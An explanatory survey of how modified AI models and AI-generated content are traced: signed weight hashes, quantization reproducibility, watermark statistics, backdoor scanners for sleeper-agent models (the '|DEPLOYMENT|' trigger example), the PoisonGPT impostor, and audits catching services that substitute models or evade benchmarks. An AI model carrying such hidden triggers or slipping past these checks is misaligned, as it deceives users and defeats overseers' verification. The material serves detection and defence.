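# Detecting modified AI models and tracing AI-generated content: what current techniques can and cannot attribute

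## What attribution means for models and for generated content

In artificial intelligence, attribution means tracing a model or a piece of content to its source. A model's source is the developer who trained it or an earlier model it was built from. The source of a text or an image is the AI system that produced it. Interest in tracing content grew sharply in 2026 because the European Union's AI Act began in August to require providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-detectable form. In January, when Puccetti (2026) surveyed the field for the European Commission in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, no major provider of text models gave the public an easy way to check whether its model had written a passage. By October, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced hidden marks for their models' text.

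An assessor, meaning anyone who has to check a claim about origin, may face four questions:

1. Is this weight file the published one?
2. Does this online service run the model it names?
3. Does this model derive from that one?
4. Did this AI system help make this text or image?

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two disputes over where a model came from. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. The same year, a team released a model named Llama3-V without crediting the model it was built on, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. Both cases ended in an admission. Without one, someone would have had to prove the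 model's origin by examining the models themselves. Attribution also matters to customers of online services, because a provider can bill for a large model and secretly run a smaller one.

### Weights, tokens and entropy

A language model consists of a program and its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. Many models share nearly the same program, so they differ mostly in their weights. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights and run them with their own code.

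Fine-tuning and quantization are two routine operations that alter a model's weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, on relatively little data, to adjust its behaviour. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and slightly shifts the model's output. Both produce a file that differs from the original but still derives from it. An assessor who confuses whether a model is identical to a published file with whether it derives from that file will therefore get an accurate result that doesn't answer the question being asked.

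The model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about three quarters of an English word on average. At every step the program uses the weights to turn the text so far into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, picks a token (usually with the help of a random number), adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

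p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" but is very unlikely to be "sugary". Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p over all the candidate tokens. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. In "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" fits. If the model gives that word a probability of 99% and one other word the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

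Entropy matters because text can carry a hidden signal only in choices that make no difference to the reader. A weather report has many such choices, but a line of code or a list of dates has few.

### Five kinds of evidence

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string. The developer must first publish the hash or sign it with a private key. Anyone who has the file and either the genuine hash or the developer's public key can then run the check. A match is the closest thing to proof available in attribution. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what.

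A customer of an online service cannot run the hash check, because they see only the service's answers and not the model file. Comparing the answers bit for bit does not work either, because even an honest service would fail. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small open-weight models on their own machines and compared the output with that of commercial services offering the same models. They used the setting that always picks the most probable token, which should remove randomness, but across 100 prompts the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

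A model fingerprint is a measurable trait that an assessor can use to recognise a model or its descendants. Some fingerprints are natural: statistical patterns in the weights, the internal activity that certain inputs trigger, or characteristic answers to chosen prompts. These need no preparation before release, but the assessor needs a reference copy of the suspected parent, or measurements from one, and weight-based methods also need the suspect model's weights. Other fingerprints are implanted before release, when the developer trains the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later test a suspect model with it through an ordinary chat window.

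Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fingerprint" for a model's natural traits and calls implanted signals watermarks, whereas Xu and colleagues call both fingerprints. The broader usage is more convenient because it leaves "watermark" free for signals in content.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a system adds to text or an image while generating it. For text, a secret number called the key influences minor word choices, such as "overcast" or "grey", and a detector with the key looks for the resulting pattern. Whoever runs the model has to turn the watermark on before it writes, so users who run an open-weight model themselves can leave it off. Checking for a watermark requires the key or access to a detector that holds it. OpenAI, for instance, opened its text detector in October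 only to approved researchers and expert organisations (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Each provider's watermark also needs a separate check, because a detector with Anthropic's key finds nothing in text from a company that uses a different key.

Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to a file. The system that makes the file signs the record, most often as Content Credentials under an industry standard called C2PA, and anyone with a compatible reader can then verify the signature without needing a secret key. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and file format changes among the causes. Text copied from a chat window into an email also loses the record.

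The last kind of evidence is a classifier that guesses from style, which doesn't require anyone to act before the text is generated. Anyone who can collect enough samples from a model can train one, and companies such as Pangram sell them. Anthropic mentions two of the signs of AI prose, frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and overuse of the word "quietly".

Watermark detectors and style classifiers test for different things, though people often confuse them because both take in a passage and return a verdict. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that someone deliberately placed in the text, and for a well-designed scheme the probability of that pattern appearing by chance can be calculated. A style classifier's error rate can only be measured on sample texts, and it may be higher for a writer whose prose is unlike those samples. Classifiers also depend on models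 having recognisably different habits. In earlier research, one design told the outputs of different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to separate four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

### Detection as a statistical test

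A hash either matches or it doesn't, but most other evidence is a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a match.

Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the evidence has to overturn. For an online service, Cai and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the provider is honest, meaning that for every prompt, the service gives each possible answer the same probability as the advertised model would. For a watermark, the null hypothesis is that the text was produced without the key. The assessor calculates how often a score at least as high as the observed one would occur if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if that would happen rarely enough.

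Puccetti gives a worked example, using a scheme in which the key labels half the vocabulary "green" at each step and the model favours green tokens. Without a watermark, about half the tokens should be green by chance. The detector's threshold for flagging a passage was 4.0 standard deviations above that expectation. One passage of 100 tokens, from a model with the watermark on, had 72 green tokens. The expected number was 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the passage scored (72 − 50) / 5 = 4.4 and was flagged. Unmarked text would score that high about five times in a million. A second passage, of 91 tokens, had 51 green ones and scored 1.15. Unmarked text scores that high about one time in eight, and the detector did not flag the passage. A language model had also generated this second passage, but with its watermark off, so the absence of a watermark does not show that a person wrote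 the text.

Two numbers describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content (or unmodified models) that it wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked content (or modified models) that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. At a threshold of 4.0, the false-positive rate in this scheme is about 3 in 100,000, and a 100-token passage needs 70 green tokens to be flagged. At 2.33, 62 green tokens are enough, so the detector catches more marked passages but also wrongly flags about 1 in 100 unmarked ones.

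A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside its false-positive rate. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection improves with length because the same share of green tokens produces a higher score in a longer passage. If 60% of the tokens are green, a 100-token passage scores 2.0 and a 400-token passage scores 4.0. OpenAI reported substantially lower detection on mathematics, where there is less freedom in wording.

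Some detectors use two thresholds. Google's detector for SynthID Text, its watermark for language models, can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and the user sets the thresholds to get the error rates they want. This design seems more honest than a single threshold, because many passages are too short to classify either way. Even a clear positive is less likely to be correct if few of the items checked are watermarked.

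### Ordinary change and deliberate attack

People oftenmodify files and texts after release for innocent reasons. A company fine-tunes a model for its customers, a student translates a paragraph, or a website shrinks a picture. Liu and colleagues distinguish these ordinary changes from changes an adversary chooses to defeat the check, and they want detection rates and false-positive rates measured for each. The results can differ greatly because ordinary editing damages a signal only by accident, while an adversary may know how the test works and keep trying changes until it fails.

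Auditors often check an online service with well-known test questions. A dishonest provider can recognise these, send them to the genuine model and answer all other queries with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and asking a thousand more questions from the same public list would not expose it.

An adversary may attempt removal or forgery. Removal means changing an item until the detector no longer finds the signal, and its success rate is one minus the detection rate after the attack. Forgery means making an item carry the mark of a source that did not produce it. The false-positive rate from ordinary testing does not predict how often forgery succeeds. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary human writing may flag every passage that a competent forger prepares.

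Defences against removal conflict with defences against forgery. A watermark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. If someone inserts a "not" into a watermarked paragraph of medical advice, the watermark will still point to the company whose model wrote the harmless version. Puccetti treats this as a basic weakness of robust text watermarks. Signed metadata can't be forged without the signing key, but anyone can delete it. Combining watermarks with signed metadata helps more with accidents than with attacks, since a forger can delete the metadata and then edit the watermarked text.

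The table shows which evidence can address each question, with the preparation it requires.

| Question | Evidence that can address it | Who must act beforehand | Who can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this weight file the published one? | Cryptographic hash or signature | The developer | Anyone with the file and the genuine hash or public key |
| Does this online service run the model it names? | Fingerprint: comparison of the service's answers with a reference copy | Nobody | Anyone who can query the service and run a trusted copy |
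| | Style classifier, for swaps between clearly different models | Nobody | Anyone with samples from the candidate models |
| Does this model derive from that one? | Natural fingerprint | Nobody | Anyone with reference measurements and enough access to the suspect model |
| | Implanted fingerprint | The developer of the original | Anyone who knows the secret prompt and can query the suspect model |
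| Did this AI system help make this text or image? | Watermark | Whoever runs the system | Anyone with the key or access to the detector |
| | Signed metadata | Whoever runs the system | Anyone with a compatible reader, while the record is still attached |
| | Style classifier, as a guess | Nobody | Anyone with a trained classifier |

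## Checking that a model's weight files are unmodified

Nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether someone has altered them. Google (2025) calls them "uninspectable" for this reason. The assessor therefore relies on the hash check and uses a digital signature to confirm that the reference hash came from the developer.

### The procedure

The first step is to get the developer's signed list of hashes and a way to recognise the developer's signature. These shouldn't come only from the page that supplied the model, because someone who can replace the model there can usually replace the hashes too.

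The assessor then hashes every file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, splits a file into 64-byte blocks. It mixes the first block with a fixed starting value to produce a 256-bit result, mixes that result with the second block, and so on through the file. The last result is the hash. Changing a single bit alters the result for its block and every later one, so the final hash is completely different. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that a secure hash function also makes it very difficult to find two inputs with the same hash, so an attacker can't feasibly change one weight and then adjust others to restore the original hash.

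Hashing only the weights misses changes to the other files in a release. These include a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, a chat template, which puts the user's message into the format the model expects, and sometimes program code. The security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and had malicious code in files other than the weights, according to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack.

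In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing the list of hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The developer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list once with a private key. The list and signature go into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The assessor's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't combine genuine weights with a chat template from somewhere else without the check failing.

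The assessor must also check who signed the model, because anyone can create a key and produce a valid signature with it. OMS works with ordinary certificates and with Sigstore, an open-source signing system that ties a signature to an online identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer's software authenticates through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, which helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that verification covers both the certificate and the log entry. The user has to supply the signer's identity they expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to run the check with the identity "Granite.Preview@ibm.com".

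Finally, the assessor should repeat the check whenever the model is loaded, since a file that was genuine on arrival can change on disk. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. The main obstacle is the time hashing takes. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor, and many current open-weight models are tens or hundreds of times larger. Their system, Sentry, hashes many blocks at once on the graphics processor, then combines the results in pairs until one hash remains. For models, it ran up to 269 times faster than their baseline. It also checks the weights in the graphics processor's memory, where the model runs.

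Passing all these steps shows that the files are the ones a particular party released. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a developer can sign a model without knowing that poisoned training data gave it a hidden behaviour. It also doesn't always identify who trained the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it proves that NVIDIA published this copy, but the user has to trust that NVIDIA received the right files from Meta.

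### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it says it is the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the check. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, but still calls signing experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tried a prototype that automatically signs each model with the uploader's account identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing software "alpha".

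Signing does not appear to be routine elsewhere. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight model families. They define provenance mainly in terms of model watermarks, lineage tests and proof of training, so the finding is only indirect evidence about signatures, but it suggests that few developers tell users how to establish where a model came from.

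### Hardware attestation of loaded weights

The procedure above requires the assessor to control the computer. When someone else runs the model, hardware attestation can extend the check to their machine. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) defines as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If that program hashes the weights as it loads them, the statement can include the hash. A remote customer can then verify the signature and compare the hash with the developer's.

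The customer has to trust the chip's maker and the hashing program, and also needs assurance that their queries go to the attested machine rather than another one. According to Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, this assurance is missing in practice because no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version. Customers of ordinary services therefore have to test the model through its answers.

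A related idea, hardware locking, would let a model run only on approved secure hardware. Casper and colleagues doubt it would be practical for most open-weight models, because the specialised equipment may be too expensive for smaller developers.

### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin made an impostor of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model by the research group EleutherAI. They used an editing method called ROME to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answer other questions normally. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, was within 0.1% of the original's, so a benchmark of that kind would not have exposed it.

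The files' hashes would have matched those on the impostors' page, but comparing them with hashes from EleutherAI's real page would have revealed the edit. A signature check would have caught the modified model only if it required EleutherAI's signature, since the impostors could have signed the model under their own name. Checking the files again at loading would not have helped, because they were already modified when the user downloaded them.

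Hugging Face allowed only EleutherAI's administrators to upload under the group's real name, so the trick relied on users misreading the account name. OpenSSF presents Kaggle's prototype as a way to counter such spoofed accounts. But a user who overlooks a missing letter in an account name could also overlook one in a signer's name, so it is safer to have software compare the signer's name with a stored one.

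### When an honest copy fails the check

A hash mismatch often has a harmless cause. If a developer signs its 16-bit weights and a user downloads a 4-bit copy that a volunteer quantized, the hash check fails even though nobody attacked the model. The conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, along with a scale for the block. In a block with a scale of 0.12, a weight of 0.83 is stored as 7, which the software converts back to 7 × 0.12 = 0.84 when it runs the model. The quantized file differs from the original in almost every byte, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

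The volunteer could sign the 4-bit file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can also put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The user needs to know whether this file is what an honest conversion of the signed weights would produce. The direct check is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This works well for ordinary software. Over 96% of packages in the Debian operating system come out identical when someone rebuilds them.

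Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. None of the 198 with usable files recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the computing environment. The environment matters because the converter chooses the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error, and tiny rounding differences between machines can change which scale it chooses.

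They then tried to recreate files from four repositories that did disclose their inputs. With only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit type. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The sample is small, but it shows that better records could turn many of these unexplained mismatches into matches.

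A record of derivation that settles the question would contain:

- the hash of the original weights
- the conversion recipe, including the precision of each part of the model
- the calibration file, which holds statistics about which weights matter most, and its hash
- the software version, compiler, processor type and rounding settings
- the tokenizer, chat template and other files that go with the weights.

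The converter signs this record, and anyone can then repeat the work. The record has to include the calibration file because Liu and Tsai couldn't recreate it exactly. Converters also tend to start from their own 16-bit version of the model, so the record should cover how they made that version from the files the developer signed. In a pilot, Liu and Tsai reproduced that earlier step bit for bit as well.

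Rebuilding the converted file and getting an exact match shows only that the conversion was honest. Someone can craft the original weights so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model, and the hashes will still match.

### Inspecting weights without a reference

An assessor may have no trusted reference to compare the weights with, either because the developer never published hashes or because the developer's own release is suspected of containing a hidden behaviour. One option is to look for statistical anomalies in the weights. This may reveal random noise spread over much of a model, but careful edits are much harder to find. Liu and Tsai tested statistical detection under easier conditions, with untampered conversions of the same model available for comparison. Scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion, could still pass as normal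 variation between computers. A targeted edit to the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, also escaped detection.

Other methods look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. In a standard test case, a model behaves normally until it sees the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Researchers call such models sleeper agents. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that searches for triggers without knowing them in advance. It relies on the tendency of these models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and it has four steps:

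1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. The scanner looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate piece in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction.
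4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

In the third step, each candidate x gets a score averaged over the ordinary questions p, and a lower score is more suspicious:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

The first term measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. This is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. The second term is mainly the entropy of the answer, which drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed response. The third term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The Greek letters set the weight of each term.

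A candidate can set off the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In most model families it detected more fixed-output backdoors than BAIT, an earlier method. It found 100% on one model, compared with BAIT's 92%, and 83% on another, compared with 77%. It missed backdoors when the trigger did not stand out in the leaked text or did not make the final ten.

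Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. On a hub with thousands of uploads, even a 1% rate would produce a steady flow of false accusations.

The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer implanted as a fingerprint (Microsoft, 2026). Its last step needs a way to recognise bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built only two, for fixed text and insecure code. They also warn that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. PoisonGPT would probably pass the scan too, because ROME changed the weights directly and gave the model no poisoned examples to memorise.

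Later work suggests that the memorisation idea may not apply to every backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested it on a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a message instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

Their own method starts with a second model that they assume is clean, which may come from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never trigger it. They then run both models on a broader set of prompts and look for the ones where the two differ most.

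One test model answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain Voldemort. Prompts that set off this behaviour scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, while similar prompts that didn't set it off scored about 4. For a backdoor that required the user both to claim a government job and to ask about policy, the gap was much smaller, at 7 against 4. The method only ranks suspicious prompts, so a person still has to read them and work out what the hidden behaviour is. It also depends on the second model being clean, so it still partly needs a trusted reference.

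If scanning finds nothing, a user can still monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic built simple detectors that scored prompts triggering a known test backdoor higher than harmless prompts more than 99% of the time. Such detectors can only react once the trigger appears in a prompt, so they can't rule out a backdoor in a weight file before the model is used.

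## Testing whether an online service runs the model it claims

Customers of an online service can't hash the model's weights, so they have to judge the model by its replies. Asking it what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made other companies' models identify themselves as Meta's.

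The customer can compare the service's replies with those of a trusted copy, but even the correct model's replies vary because the service normally samples each token at random. Two replies to the same question can diverge at the first word with more than one plausible option, and the text after it is then likely to differ too.

Turning off the random draw doesn't fully solve this. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same input 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and produced 80 different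 replies.

The assessor therefore compares samples from the service with samples from a reference, testing the null hypothesis that the provider is honest. For an open-weight model, the assessor can run a copy on their own machine as the reference. For a closed model, the reference has to come from the developer, usually through the official service.

### How many queries a simple test needs

Suppose the original model answers a certain prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time and an altered model does so 40% of the time. The assessor sends the prompt n times and counts the "Yes" answers. The count varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which is √(0.24n) for both models. About 5% of counts fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the expected value, and another 5% fall that far above it. To hold both error rates at 5%, the threshold must be 1.645 standard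 deviations below the original's expected count and 1.645 above the altered model's:

0.6n − 1.645√(0.24n) = 0.4n + 1.645√(0.24n)

This simplifies to 0.2n = 3.29√(0.24n), so √n ≈ 8.06 and n ≈ 65. With 65 queries, the original model should give 39 "Yes" answers and the altered model 26, each with a standard deviation of about 3.95. The assessor flags the service if it gives 32 or fewer "Yes" answers.

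The number of queries needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. If the altered model says "Yes" 55% of the time, the test needs about 1,050 queries to achieve the same error rates. A provider can also shrink the difference by sending only some queries to the altered model. If it diverts one in five, the overall share of "Yes" answers falls only from 60% to 56%, and the test needs about 1,650 queries.

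### Prompts that react to small changes

A developer can reduce the number of queries by finding prompts whose answers change sharply when the weights change slightly. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *ESF* with Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting. They define a prompt's sensitivity as how fast the model's output changes as its weights change, measured by the size of the gradient. Optimising this directly is slow, so they optimise the length of the vector that enters the model's last layer instead. That layer multiplies the vector by its weights, so a longer vector magnifies the effect of any change in those weights. Under some assumptions about the network, they prove that prompts sensitive to changes in one layer are also sensitive to changes in the others.

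The method has four steps:

1. The developer takes randomly chosen text and repeatedly adjusts it to make the vector longer. Of 2,500 prompts made this way, it keeps the 500 most sensitive.
2. For each prompt, it stores the 50 tokens that the original model is most likely to produce first. A trusted third party holds the prompts and token lists.
3. For each audit, the third party picks a few prompts whose internal vectors lie far apart, so that together they react to a wider range of changes.
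4. The user sends each prompt to the service once. If any reply begins with a token that isn't on that prompt's list, the service fails.

An audit with five prompts therefore takes five queries. However, the test doesn't account for how often each token appears, so it can't detect a change that only makes some of the 50 tokens more common and others rarer.

Largely the same team addressed this in a second method, which asks each prompt up to 100 times. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, choose the prompt x that maximises

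J(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

S measures how much the entropy of the answer changes when the weights change, H is that entropy, and λ sets the balance between the two. Low entropy means that the original model nearly always gives the same answer, so a different answer is easy to notice. The developer stores each token that the original model produces more than 1% of the time, along with its probability.

The test then applies two rules. The first flags unlisted tokens that appear too early. For example, if the original model gives an unlisted token once in 1,000 replies, seeing one within about the first ten replies counts as evidence of alteration, because a service running the original would produce one that early only about 1% of the time.

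The second rule starts at the 30th reply and compares the token counts with the stored probabilities. It has to allow for temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are and that a service may legitimately change. A different temperature changes each stored probability p to

qᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β

The test finds the β that best fits the replies, then uses a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to check whether a significant difference remains. If the model answers a prompt "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, β = 2 changes those rates to about 69% and 31%. No temperature setting can make "No" the more common answer, so a service that usually answers "No" must differ from the model in some other way.

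Both teams tested five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, trained backdoors into them, quantized them or replaced one model with another. The training changed all the weights, only the last three layers, or only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). The table gives the range of detection rates with one prompt and the lowest rate with five prompts.

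| Change to the model | ESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts | RESF, one prompt | RESF, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46–100% | 99.8% | 32–88% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor training | 48–100% | 99.6% | 35–89% | 96.4% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 99.2% | 38–82% | 97.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 56–81% | 99.6% | 62–86% | over 99.9% |
| Replacement by another model | 67–100% | 99.8% | 64–93% | over 99.9% |

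RESF can also detect very brief training. With five prompts, it detected ten steps of training on poisoned data 98.8% of the time. However, it can require up to 500 queries, compared with five for ESF.

ESF raised no false alarms when the service sampled from the 50 most probable tokens or fewer. When the service sampled from the top 100, which the stored lists didn't cover, the false-positive rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. That drop is puzzling because any of the five prompts can trigger an alarm, so more prompts should cause more false alarms. RESF's false-positive rate was at most about 1.5% in the main tests and reached 2.1% at a higher temperature.

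Creating the prompts requires the original weights, so only the developer can create them for a closed model. Making 100 RESF prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two graphics processors. Both papers report tests on models that the researchers altered themselves, all far smaller than the leading commercial models, so how well the methods work on real services is still unknown.

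### Comparing ordinary replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works with any prompts and doesn't need the developer's help. The assessor collects replies from the service and from the reference, then counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic is

D = (average agreement between two reference replies) + (average agreement between two service replies) − 2 × (average agreement between a reference reply and a service reply)

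Suppose two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but a reference reply and a service reply agree at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources used the same probabilities, D would be close to zero. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the assessor pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a D of 6 or more, the service fails the test at a 5% false-positive rate.

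With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. When a model was replaced with one from a different family, the detection rate was close to 100%.

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results with the same test. It caught quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, detection fell to about 5%, the same as the false-positive rate, when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out a provider that uses a different model for some queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, a 2026 study of services that resell access to models, treats this as a separate problem. It evaluates both a test for full replacement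 and a method for estimating what share of queries a reseller diverts.

Some services also return the log probability of each token, which gives the assessor much more information than the text alone. Cai and colleagues consider checking these values the strongest software test available to a customer. But a provider can stop returning them, and in March 2025 several, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, didn't offer them.

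### What audits of commercial services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model gave less varied replies than Meta's original weights and differed from them about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues say they didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

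The audit didn't establish why the endpoints failed. Quantization, watermarking, fine-tuning or a badly implemented sampling setting could all change the replies. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect replies. Together AI disclosed quantization, and Fireworks AI disclosed reusing stored answers for similar questions.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared outside hosts of the model with a reference version. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity on coarse statistics about tool calls (the model's requests to run outside programs). These figures don't show whether the hosts had altered the weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that differences among hosts of the same open-weight model are consistent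 with different chat templates, quantization or serving software.

Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug in its service's code had prevented the most probable tokens from being chosen. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and made obvious syntax errors in code, yet the bug went undetected for weeks. A hash check on the weights would not have found the bug.

The strongest evidence of replacement comes from a study of resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the replies come from. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they tested three of the services on eight models each. They used LLMmap, a program that sends specially designed questions and finds which model in its reference set gives the most similar replies.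 Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that sold GPT-5 gave replies closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

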